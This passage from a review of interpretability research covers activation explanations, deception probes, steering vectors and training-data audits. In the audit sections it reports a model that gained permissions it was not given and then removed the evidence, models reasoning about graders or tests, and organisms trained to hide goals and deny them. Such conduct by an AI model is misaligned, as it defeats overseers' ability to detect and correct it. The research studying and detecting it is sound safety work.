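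All three checks came out as predicted. They support the claim that the activations contain information about being tested, but they don't show that this information influenced what Opus did. In the blackmail test, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Opus wrote that it suspected a test, partly because 50 random tokens can easily miss the relevant passage.

Other methods gave firmer support in some of the audit's other cases:

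- An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found examples that paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated reply.
- Opus reported 491 as the answer to a sum after a rigged tool had returned 492. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method that traces the influence of SAE features supported this account.
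- A system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) contained code that rewarded even numbers, and Opus gave even numbers to a user who had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted the edit into a change in the activation, and got more odd answers. This is evidence that the information affected behaviour, although the behaviour was fragile and did not seem to recur through Anthropic's public interface.

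Anthropic has used NLAs in later pre-release audits. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it hadn't been given, then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the NLA explanations described removing the evidence as an attempt to avoid detection. They add that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that wasn't mentioned in the prompt or the model's output.

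### Finding a motive that researchers planted

An auditing benchmark has a known right answer, so it gives a cleaner test. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits.

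Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when those agents had other interpretability tools. SAEs found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.

This is an improvement, but the NLA agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. NLAs didn't help when agents could search only the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the invented documents almost at once. When agents could also search the post-training data, they mostly looked there instead, and NLAs did raise their success rate. The choice of layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the idea of reward models. The researchers had also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals,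 because they thought the earlier rules undervalued it.

### Probes for deception

A probe needs far less computation than an NLA, but it has to learn from labelled examples of deception. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained several deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In one widely reused design, the model states the same facts when told to be honest and when told to be dishonest, and the probe learns to distinguish the two sets of activations. Because the facts are identical, the probe can't rely on their wording. A response's score is the average of the probe's scores on its tokens. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the team tested its probes on quite different material, including a model concealing insider trading.

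The team reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and could match that figure only by copying what seems to be a mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across harmless responses, when it should have used each response's average score. Pooling gives long responses more weight, so a few short responses with high scores hardly affect the threshold, which can end up too low. With the threshold corrected, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

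### What counts as a lie?

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which the model says something it believes to be false, since a false statement may be an honest error. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers can confidently label few such examples. They treat a model as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps predict its behavior.

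The easiest way to get a false statement from a model is to ask for one, but a model that lies on instruction may not be trying to mislead anyone. In one common test, the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance but also described the agent's rigid posture and calm face, which reads more like fiction than deceit. A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere. A model trained to give false answers may also do so by reflex, without intending to deceive.

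These ambiguities affect what probes learn. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted a statement as a lie if it contradicted what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. This definition is debatable for role-play but useful for protecting readers from falsehoods. The Apollo design described above ranked true answers above false ones with an AUROC of 0.862 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant. When both kinds of answer followed the same character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

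One reason is that the probes had partly learned to detect disobedience. In another test, the prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probes compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes did worse than chance, and the Apollo design had an AUROC of 0.17. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on examples that included instructions to give the wrong answer, so that obeying no longer always meant telling the truth. It reached 0.976 on the characters with the shared prompt. It also got a perfect score on the bracket test, but they had designed it to avoid confusing obedience with truth.

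### Detecting lies about hidden goals

Cooney and colleagues tried to make models whose lies they could verify. They trained 13 "model organisms", models with a deliberately implanted behaviour, to reason openly about a secret but deny it in their answers. One believed that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating the user's words into French but, when asked, said it had no information about the user's gender. The French translation suggests a belief that affects more than the memorised denial.

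They tested the Apollo design, a probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", and an older method that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies labeled as lies and the share of honest answers labeled as honest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
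|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The failure is partly due to the thresholds, which came from ordinary conversations. The Apollo design could still partly separate lies from honest answers (AUROC 0.75), even though its verdicts were close to guessing. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

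More varied training data seems to help a lot. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts. In most of them, the context shows whether a statement is false, as when an assistant misreports a tool's result. Their more elaborate probes read many tokens across six layers. After the model has acted, software adds a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compares the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

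The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on agents carrying out a hidden task, against 0.977 for the best text monitor. At a 1% false positive rate on the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the relevant steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. But the text monitors did not have access to the agents' reasoning. The agents had also been told to pursue the hidden task, so these results are not evidence about models that choose to deceive.

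The same researchers also tested eight models trained to have hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, their probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. But a much simpler method, comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie, did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. On these models, then, reading the activations added little to asking the question and comparing the probabilities of the two answers.

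Hollinsworth and colleagues built the eighth model to recommend a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. When the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials that it had the goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in the free setting. An auditor who asks only in that setting would get a denial that the probe would rarely flag.

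## Does steering with features work reliably on new inputs?

Steering is meant to change what a model does, whereas a probe only detects something, such as a false denial. Steering edits the model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone, so an operator can turn the edit on for one request and off for the next, which is much easier than retraining. (Developers can also steer a model during training, but that changes what it learns.) To be useful, the edit also has to work on prompts its designers didn't anticipate.

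### Adding and removing a direction

The simplest edit adds a vector $v$ to the activation $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept. The vector is often a difference between averages, like the flattery direction (2, 0) in the earlier example.

To remove a direction, the software subtracts however much of it the activation contains:

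$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ rescaled to length 1. The flattering text at (2.5, 4) becomes (0, 4), and so does any other text whose second number is 4. Adding $-0.5v$ instead moves every text by (−1, 0), whether or not it contains any flattery. Removal can overshoot too. Neutral texts averaged 1 in the first position, so a value of 0 is lower than normal.

With an SAE, the software can set one component's strength $f_i$ to a chosen value $c$, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do:

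$$h' = h + (c - f_i)\,d_i$$

Setting $c$ to 0 removes the component. Everything else in the activation stays the same, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The best layer to steer depends on the model. An early layer may not have computed the concept yet, and a late one leaves few layers to process the change. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested steering at every layer on held-out questions. Layer 13 worked well for many behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, as did layer 21 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

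Steering has no visible effect when the added vector is too small, and it damages the text when the vector is too large. One likely reason for the damage is that most models rescale the activation to a standard length before each layer processes it. Suppose the activation has length 10 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. Adding a vector of length 5 gives a total length of 11.2, so rescaling shrinks the original activation to 89% of its former size. Adding a vector of length 30 shrinks it to 32%, and the later layers then receive a strong signal for the concept and a faint one for the user's question.

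Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that steering more strongly made answers less relevant to the user's instruction with every method they tried. At earlier layers, steering too strongly also made the answers express the intended concept less.

### The same vector can have opposite effects

Tan and colleagues built steering vectors from 40 datasets, most of them about a particular behaviour or personality trait, and tested them on multiple-choice questions. They steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, measured how much it preferred the answer that showed the behaviour, and fitted a line to the results. The line slopes upward if steering works as intended and downward if it has the opposite effect.

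The slopes varied widely between questions about the same behaviour, and in several datasets almost half were negative. An average can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and half have a slope of −1, the average is 1, so the vector looks useful even though it has the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions.

Some of the variation came from the format of the questions. Certain vectors worked better when the target answer was labelled "A", and others when it was labelled "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. A vector can therefore depend on details unrelated to the behaviour, even when the training examples are balanced.

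They then added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompts and reused vectors built without those instructions. Vectors that had worked well before mostly still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between old and new prompts for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The effect was weaker on average, though, and for some behaviours it largely disappeared. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

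A developer can look for signs that a steering vector will be unreliable before using it. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in the same Llama model. Vectors were more reliable when the differences between paired positive and negative training examples pointed the same way, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along the vector. The vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs differ by (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2), the average is (2, 0), which is close to both. If they differ by (2, 3) and (2, −3), the average is still (2, 0), but it points 56° away from each. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction approximates some behaviours poorly.

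A deployed system also can't choose a new steering strength for every prompt. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed one strength for each method and varied the prompts. On a set of questions about hallucination, a difference-in-averages vector raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's score from 0.59 to 0.78. The steered score fell to 0.67 with a role-playing preamble and to 0.72 with a reworded template. In three other models, the same changes moved the score by 0.05 or less, sometimes upwards. Some methods failed even on ordinary prompts. One that used principal components lowered the Llama score from 0.59 to 0.36.

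### Is steering better than asking?

Someone who wants a model to behave differently can simply tell it to. Wu and colleagues compared this with steering on 500 concepts. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards each concept while the models answered ordinary instructions, and a judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

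$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

The overall score is 0 if any of the three component scores is 0, so an answer that is full of the concept but ignores the question gets a 0. Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concept in a text.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a learned edit to activations | not tested | 0.741 |
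| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE component, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE component, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was clearly the best method for steering. The linear probe was among the worst, although it was among the best at detecting a concept. Choosing SAE components with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

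Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it doesn't change the model's weights, so the line between steering and fine-tuning is blurred. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) points out that most studies compare steering methods with each other or with prompting, rather than with fine-tuning.

SAEs can do better than they did in this test. Jørgensen and Hansen matched components of SAEs for the larger Gemma model to tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each component. On tags from several forums, steering scored about as well as LoRA had in Wu and colleagues' test, but still below prompting. Some of the improvement may come from easier concepts, because the tags were simpler than the concepts LoRA was tested on, and prompting also scored higher on them. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled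 damage" and consider it more useful for research than for production.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, did beat prompting on the same benchmark, by studying what a prompt does inside the model. They compared activations with and without an instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations of some tokens a lot and hardly affected others, whereas a fixed steering vector pushes equally hard on all of them. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

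$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\,v$$

In their best version, they trained $w$, $b$ and $v$ at every layer to make the steered activations match those produced by a successful prompt. This version scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting.

Varying the strength doesn't explain all of this gain. An edit to only one layer of the larger model, trained to imitate the prompt, scored 0.903 with a fixed strength and 0.900 with a varying one. A plain difference in averages scored only 0.322 at that layer, so learning from the prompt's effect seems to matter more than varying the strength.

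The method was less consistent on formatting instructions, such as a request for a certain number of sections. With the best all-layer version, the smaller Gemma model followed 68.7% of them, compared with 66.8% with prompting. The larger Gemma model followed 71.9%, compared with 85.7% with prompting. Adding a single-layer edit to the prompt raised the larger model's figure from 85.7% to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. The same combination raised Mistral-7B's figure from 61.8% to 85.5%, but its coherence score fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

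In a wider test in October 2026, prompting largely regained its lead over steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models, and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, bias and resistance to jailbreaks as well as on relevance and fluency. Some steering methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did, but all of those had more side effects. This conclusion depends partly on weighting eleven measures of damage equally, so a developer who cares about only one of them might reach a different conclusion.

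Yang and colleagues also applied methods set up on English prompts to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, keeping the strength the same. The table gives some of their results for the smaller model. The concept and relevance scores each run from 0 to 2, and the last column shows how much of the improvement in the overall score remained in the new language.

| Method | Gain in concept score, English → other languages | Loss of relevance, English → other languages | Overall improvement kept |
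|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 92% |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's all-layer method | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.32 → 0.56 | 66% |
| Difference in averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 46% |

The vectors mostly still introduced the concept in the new languages, but they damaged the rest of the answer more. For the vector computed as a difference in averages, the loss of relevance more than doubled while the gain in the concept score stayed the same, so checking only for the concept would have missed the added damage.

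### Steering only when a probe detects a fault

All these methods edit the activations even on inputs that the model would have handled well without steering. A more selective system could steer only when a probe detects an error.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct wrong answers to trivia questions. They trained probes to recognise when each of seven models was answering wrongly, then pushed the model's activations along the probe's direction at one layer, just before the first word of the answer. They tried six strengths, three each way, and no wrong answer became correct in any model.

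Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany errors without causing them, or that the edit was the wrong size or in the wrong place. A more basic obstacle is that a single direction for "wrong answer" doesn't specify the right one, and a model that never learned a fact can't supply it.

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, September 2026) avoided this obstacle by putting the facts in the prompt. Each prompt lists pairs of things and tasks, such as "lamp: polish" and "gate: repair", followed by distracting text. The model must then name the task paired with one of the things. The pairs change every time, so the model can't answer from memory.

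The researchers trained a probe to identify the correct task from the activation at the end of the question. With eight pairs in the prompt, the probe was right on about 32% of the questions that the model got wrong, averaged over 14 models, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight tasks. To check that the probe wasn't just picking the most recent pair, they kept the list fixed and asked about each thing in turn. The probe identified the matching task about half the time, averaged over 16 models, though individual models ranged from 11% to 98%. Always picking the most recent pair would be right 12.5% of the time.

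The repair works by comparing two answers. Let $e$ be the task that the model is about to name and $\hat c$ the task that the probe reads. The researchers averaged the training activations for each task, giving $\mu_e$ and $\mu_{\hat c}$, and pushed the activation from one towards the other:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e}{\lVert \mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e \rVert}$$

The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the push was half as long as the activation. If the probe's prediction matches the model's answer, the rule leaves the activation unchanged. Applying the rule doesn't require the correct answer, but the researchers needed labelled examples of the same kind of question to train the probe and choose the layer.

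The repair test used six pairs and a longer block of distracting text. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 0.168 on average (95% interval 0.066 to 0.280). The same questions were also used for two controls. One pushed equally hard in a random direction, and the other used the correct answer as the target instead of the probe's answer.

| Model | Accuracy before → after | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Repaired, random direction | Repaired, correct target |
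|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 → 0.752 | 93% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 → 0.693 | 79% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 → 0.760 | 89% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 → 0.472 | 79% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 → 0.415 | 64% | 31% | 5% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 → 0.287 | 86% | 10% | 2% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 → 0.907 | 97% | 38% | 4% | 100% |
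| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 → 0.897 | 94% | 52% | 18% | 100% |

The random pushes repaired far fewer answers, so the result depends on the direction of the push and not just on disturbing the model. The last column helps show where the failures came from. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the edit repaired 94% of wrong answers when it had the correct target but only 31% when it relied on the probe, so most of the failures came from the probe. In DeepSeek-Coder, the edit repaired only 18% even with the correct target, so a better probe would have made little difference at that layer.

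A repair can also make right answers wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 36% of its right answers, and its accuracy rose overall only because 68% of its original answers were wrong. A model that started at 90% accuracy would fall to 61% if the repair fixed wrong answers and broke right ones at the same rates. The two most accurate models in the test kept at least 94% of their right answers, but they had little room to improve.

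Raising the steering strength $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 slightly improved results for the two Pythia models, but in DeepSeek-Coder the share of correct answers that stayed correct fell from 86% to 46%. The answers were single words, so the experiment can't show how steering this strongly would affect longer text.

Prompting may be a good alternative to steering here too. In a separate test of six models, Ravulapalli and colleagues wrote the probe's answer into the prompt before the question, which raised accuracy by 0.205 on average. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy rose by 0.407, compared with 0.040 from steering, though the two tests used different numbers of pairs and different distracting text.

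### What happens to the probe and the repair under shift

Ravulapalli and colleagues tested their probe on changed inputs, but only as a detector of the model's errors. The detector's score is the probe's confidence, made negative when the probe disagrees with the model. They trained one probe for each of six models, kept it fixed, and compared its AUROC with that of the model's own confidence in its answer.

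The researchers changed the inputs in three ways, one at a time: new words in the pairs, new distracting text, and a different amount of interference. The probe did better than the model's confidence in all six models under each change. Its average advantage was 0.100 (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136), compared with 0.120 on unchanged inputs in the same models.

The probe did worse when two changes were combined. Its average advantage over the model's own confidence was about 0.07, both with new words and new text and with a new amount of interference and new text. The advantage remained positive in five of the six models, but in OLMoE-1B-7B the probe was worse than the model's own confidence by 0.081 and 0.149. That model had also shown the smallest advantage on unchanged inputs, 0.018, so a small advantage there may be a useful warning that the probe will do poorly when inputs change.

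The probe's advantage might also be smaller against detectors other than confidence. In the main test of 16 models without any shift, the researchers also compared the probe with entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. The probe's advantage was only 0.025, with an interval that included zero. They didn't repeat this comparison under the shifts.

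The researchers didn't test whether the repair would survive the same changes. They did try it on eight more models, with a fixed choice of layer, four pairs and no distracting text. It repaired between 25% and 59% of wrong answers in the four Pythia models, but at most 19% in the other four. Even with the correct target, it repaired only 13% to 38% in those four, so the layer has to suit the model. The probe also did little better than chance on a model's errors when a later instruction replaced one of the pairs, a kind of change that is common in real conversations.

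Researchers have tested ordinary steering on new instructions, role-play, reworded templates, encoded text and other languages, mostly to change multiple-choice behaviours, personality traits and which topics the model mentions. The models in these studies have at most 14 billion parameters. The studies don't establish whether a vector against deception would keep working over a long conversation or while an agent uses tools, or whether any of these vectors would still work after a model update.

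## Can features predict what a training set will teach?

Unlike steering, training changes the model's weights, so the model keeps whatever it learns, including unintended behaviors. Developers usually discover these behaviors by testing the finished model. If they could predict a training set's effects from the model's features, they could catch some unintended behaviors before paying for the training run.

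### Lessons nobody planned

A post-training set combines many smaller datasets, each with its own quirks. Suppose the people who wrote the coding examples happened to use formal English. Formal wording then helps the model predict that code comes next, so the model may learn to answer a formal question about poetry with a program.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found a very similar pattern in Tülu 3. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset. The model sometimes wrote code in reply to elaborately worded questions that had nothing to do with programming. Another dataset includes about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the airplane. After training on them, Tülu 3 also denied the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented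 the lightning rod.

To check the cause, the researchers retrained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing the corrections of false claims reduced the fault, and so did adding true claims with correct answers. Retraining gives better evidence of the cause than finding a suspicious pattern in the data, because it tests whether changing the data changes the fault.

Unintended habits learned from training data can also distort test scores. One of Tülu 3's math datasets often pairs questions in LaTeX, a notation for formulas, with answers that use sympy, a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the program's output. When the researchers added LaTeX formatting to math questions without changing their content, the model used sympy 50% more often and got more answers wrong. The habit persisted through later reinforcement learning on math problems.

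Murray and colleagues traced these faults using only text. A language model lists ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every response. To trace a fault, the software finds the 1,000 response attributes that most resemble it and counts which prompt attributes occur alongside them. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 occurred alongside formal vocabulary in the prompt. Somebody has to notice a fault before the method can trace it.

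### Breaking an update down by feature

To illustrate one way of predicting what a model will learn from training, Goodfire gives the example of a text in which a model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also teaches it to talk like a pirate all the time.

The breakdown starts from the gradient. As the model reads the text, the loss measures how badly it predicts each token. The gradient $g_t$ gives the rate at which the loss would change if each number in the activation at token $t$ increased slightly. If an SAE component has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_{i,t}$ at that token, its share of the update over $T$ tokens is

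$$c_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_{i,t}\,(d_i \cdot g_t)$$

A negative $c_i$ means that strengthening the component where it is already active would lower the loss, so training would tend to strengthen it.

In a simple example, a text has two tokens, the pirate direction is (1, 0) and the arithmetic direction is (0, 1). At "Arr", the pirate component has strength 3, the arithmetic component has strength 0, and the gradient is (−0.4, 0). At "12", the strengths are 1 and 4, and the gradient is (−0.1, −0.5). Multiplying each strength by the gradient along its direction and averaging over the two tokens gives (−1.2 − 0.1)/2 = −0.65 for the pirate component and (0 − 2)/2 = −1 for the arithmetic component. Both averages are negative, so the text pushes the model towards both components. In Goodfire's real example, the list also included components for encouraging language and for transitional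 phrases beginning with "So".

Goodfire calls this method "somewhat hacky". The formula always gives a score of 0 to a component that is inactive throughout the text, so the breakdown can't show that training will switch on something new. It also estimates the effect of a tiny change in the activations, whereas a training run makes thousands of changes to the weights. A developer who wants the model to learn the arithmetic but not the pirate style still needs a way to change what it learns.

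### Comparing preferred and rejected responses

Preference data is easier to audit as a whole, because every example has two responses to compare. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study from Goodfire, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty. The best possible trained model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability of

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

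Suppose two responses start out equally likely and differ only in that one uses bold text, which earns an extra reward of 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the bold response ends up $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as the other. DPO may teach a model to use bold text just because the preferred responses contain more of it than the rejected ones, even if nobody decided to reward it. So the concepts that best distinguish preferred from rejected responses are good guesses about what the model will learn.

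One version of the audit starts from the responses. The researchers run an SAE with about 65,000 components over both responses and record how often each fires. An SAE can split one behaviour into many narrow components, so the researchers group components that tend to fire together into 814 clusters.

Next they sort the preference pairs into 512 topics by what appears in either response, ignoring which response was preferred. If they sorted by the difference between the two responses, they would find differences within each group because that was how they had formed the groups. With their method, two pairs about violent content can share a topic even if the refusal was preferred in one and rejected in the other.

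Each component then scores +1 for a pair if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the reverse case, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score for a cluster, $u$, is the average over the cluster's components. Suppose a refusal cluster has four components. Two fire only in the rejected response, one fires in both responses, and one fires in neither. Their scores are −1, −1, 0 and 0, so $u$ is −0.5.

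For topic $k$ and cluster $m$, the quantity that matters is

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \text{average of } u_m \text{ inside topic } k \;-\; \text{average of } u_m \text{ outside it}$$

If the refusal cluster averages −0.3 on one topic and +0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.4, and the labels on that topic favour compliance. Subtracting the average elsewhere helps because preferred responses may be longer throughout the dataset, which gives most components more chances to fire.

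To rank the results, the researchers compute each difference separately on two halves of the data, keep those with the same sign in both halves, and sort by the smaller of the two effects. The sign check alone is weak because a difference due to chance would pass it about half the time, and there are more than 400,000 combinations of topic and cluster. Sorting by the smaller effect does more to keep chance results away from the top.

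The other version starts from the prompts. It groups the components that fire on similar prompts and selects the pairs whose prompts express a group most strongly. It then finds which response components differ more between the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs than in the rest of the data. This is useful when a behaviour is good in one context and bad in another. For example, a developer would want to see more refusals among preferred responses when the prompts request weapons, but not when they request ordinary advice.

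In both versions, a language model labels the clusters and people read sample pairs to see whether the labels fit.

### What the audit found in Dolci

Bhalla and colleagues tested the audit on Dolci, the open post-training data for the Olmo 3 models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci's example answers, ran the audit on Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, and then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. Ai2, the institute that makes Olmo, points out that its open training pipeline let Goodfire change one part at a time and compare the results with official checkpoints.

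The researchers sampled responses to Dolci prompts before and after DPO, and compared the actual change in each feature with the predicted change. R-squared, the share of the variation in the actual changes that the predictions account for, was 0.9 for predictions that started from the responses and 0.58 for those that started from the prompts. The 0.9 in Goodfire's announcement applies only to the predictions from responses.

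An R-squared of 0.9 is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and both the predictions and the measurements relied on SAE features. The result shows that features that distinguish the two sides of the data also tend to change in the model's writing. It doesn't establish how well the audit predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, or whether auditing the text alone would have worked as well.

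The finding about refusals has better outside support, because the researchers checked it on separate safety benchmarks. The audit identified a part of Dolci where the preferred responses comply with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. In one example, the model refused and redirected the user before DPO, but largely complied afterward, adding disclaimers. Refusals also fell in two Olmo models trained on Dolci and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Tülu 3's preference data.

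DPO also made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous. This part of the change was an improvement, so a developer who looked only at needless refusals would have concluded that the training had helped.

Starting from the prompts turned up narrower problems. The data favoured responses that:

- flattered users who proposed speculative physics theories
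- went along with requests for questionable fan fiction
- identified which benchmark a question came from
- added links when the topic was sensitive, almost all of them invented

All four behaviours became more common after DPO. The third could make later test scores less trustworthy, and a developer might not think to look for it without an audit.

### Why rare behaviours are harder to predict

The groups of prompts behind these narrower findings often make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an estimate from 260 pairs has ten times the error of one from 26,000. Ranking makes the problem worse, because some of the largest of many thousands of noisy differences will be large mostly by luck.

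Even an accurate estimate may not predict the change in the model, because 260 pairs contribute little to the total update and other pairs may have the opposite effect. Earlier training stages also matter. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger cluster of questionable fan fiction in the example answers used before DPO, so the preference pairs were reinforcing something the model had already seen. On general benchmarks for sycophancy, which means flattering or deferring to the user, the model scored high before DPO and changed only slightly afterwards. The flattery about physics did not spread into a general problem that those benchmarks could detect.

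But rare data can have large effects. Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 sometimes says Ai2 made other companies' models, even though only 220 of its 940,000 training prompts (about 0.02%) teach it that Ai2 is its developer. This may be because little else in the data contradicts those prompts. So a cluster's size is a poor guide to its risk, and an auditor can't safely ignore small clusters.

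### Simulating the training run

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict unintended behaviour without an SAE. Before training the model on a dataset, they ran it on the training examples and averaged its last-token activations across examples. They then added a multiple of this average to the model's activations while asking it test questions, and used its answers to predict how it would behave after training.

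The experiment used data that looks harmless but shifts a model's preferences toward a chosen target, a phenomenon known as subliminal learning. People and language models had already removed any example that seemed related to the target, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o could identify the risk. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
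|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

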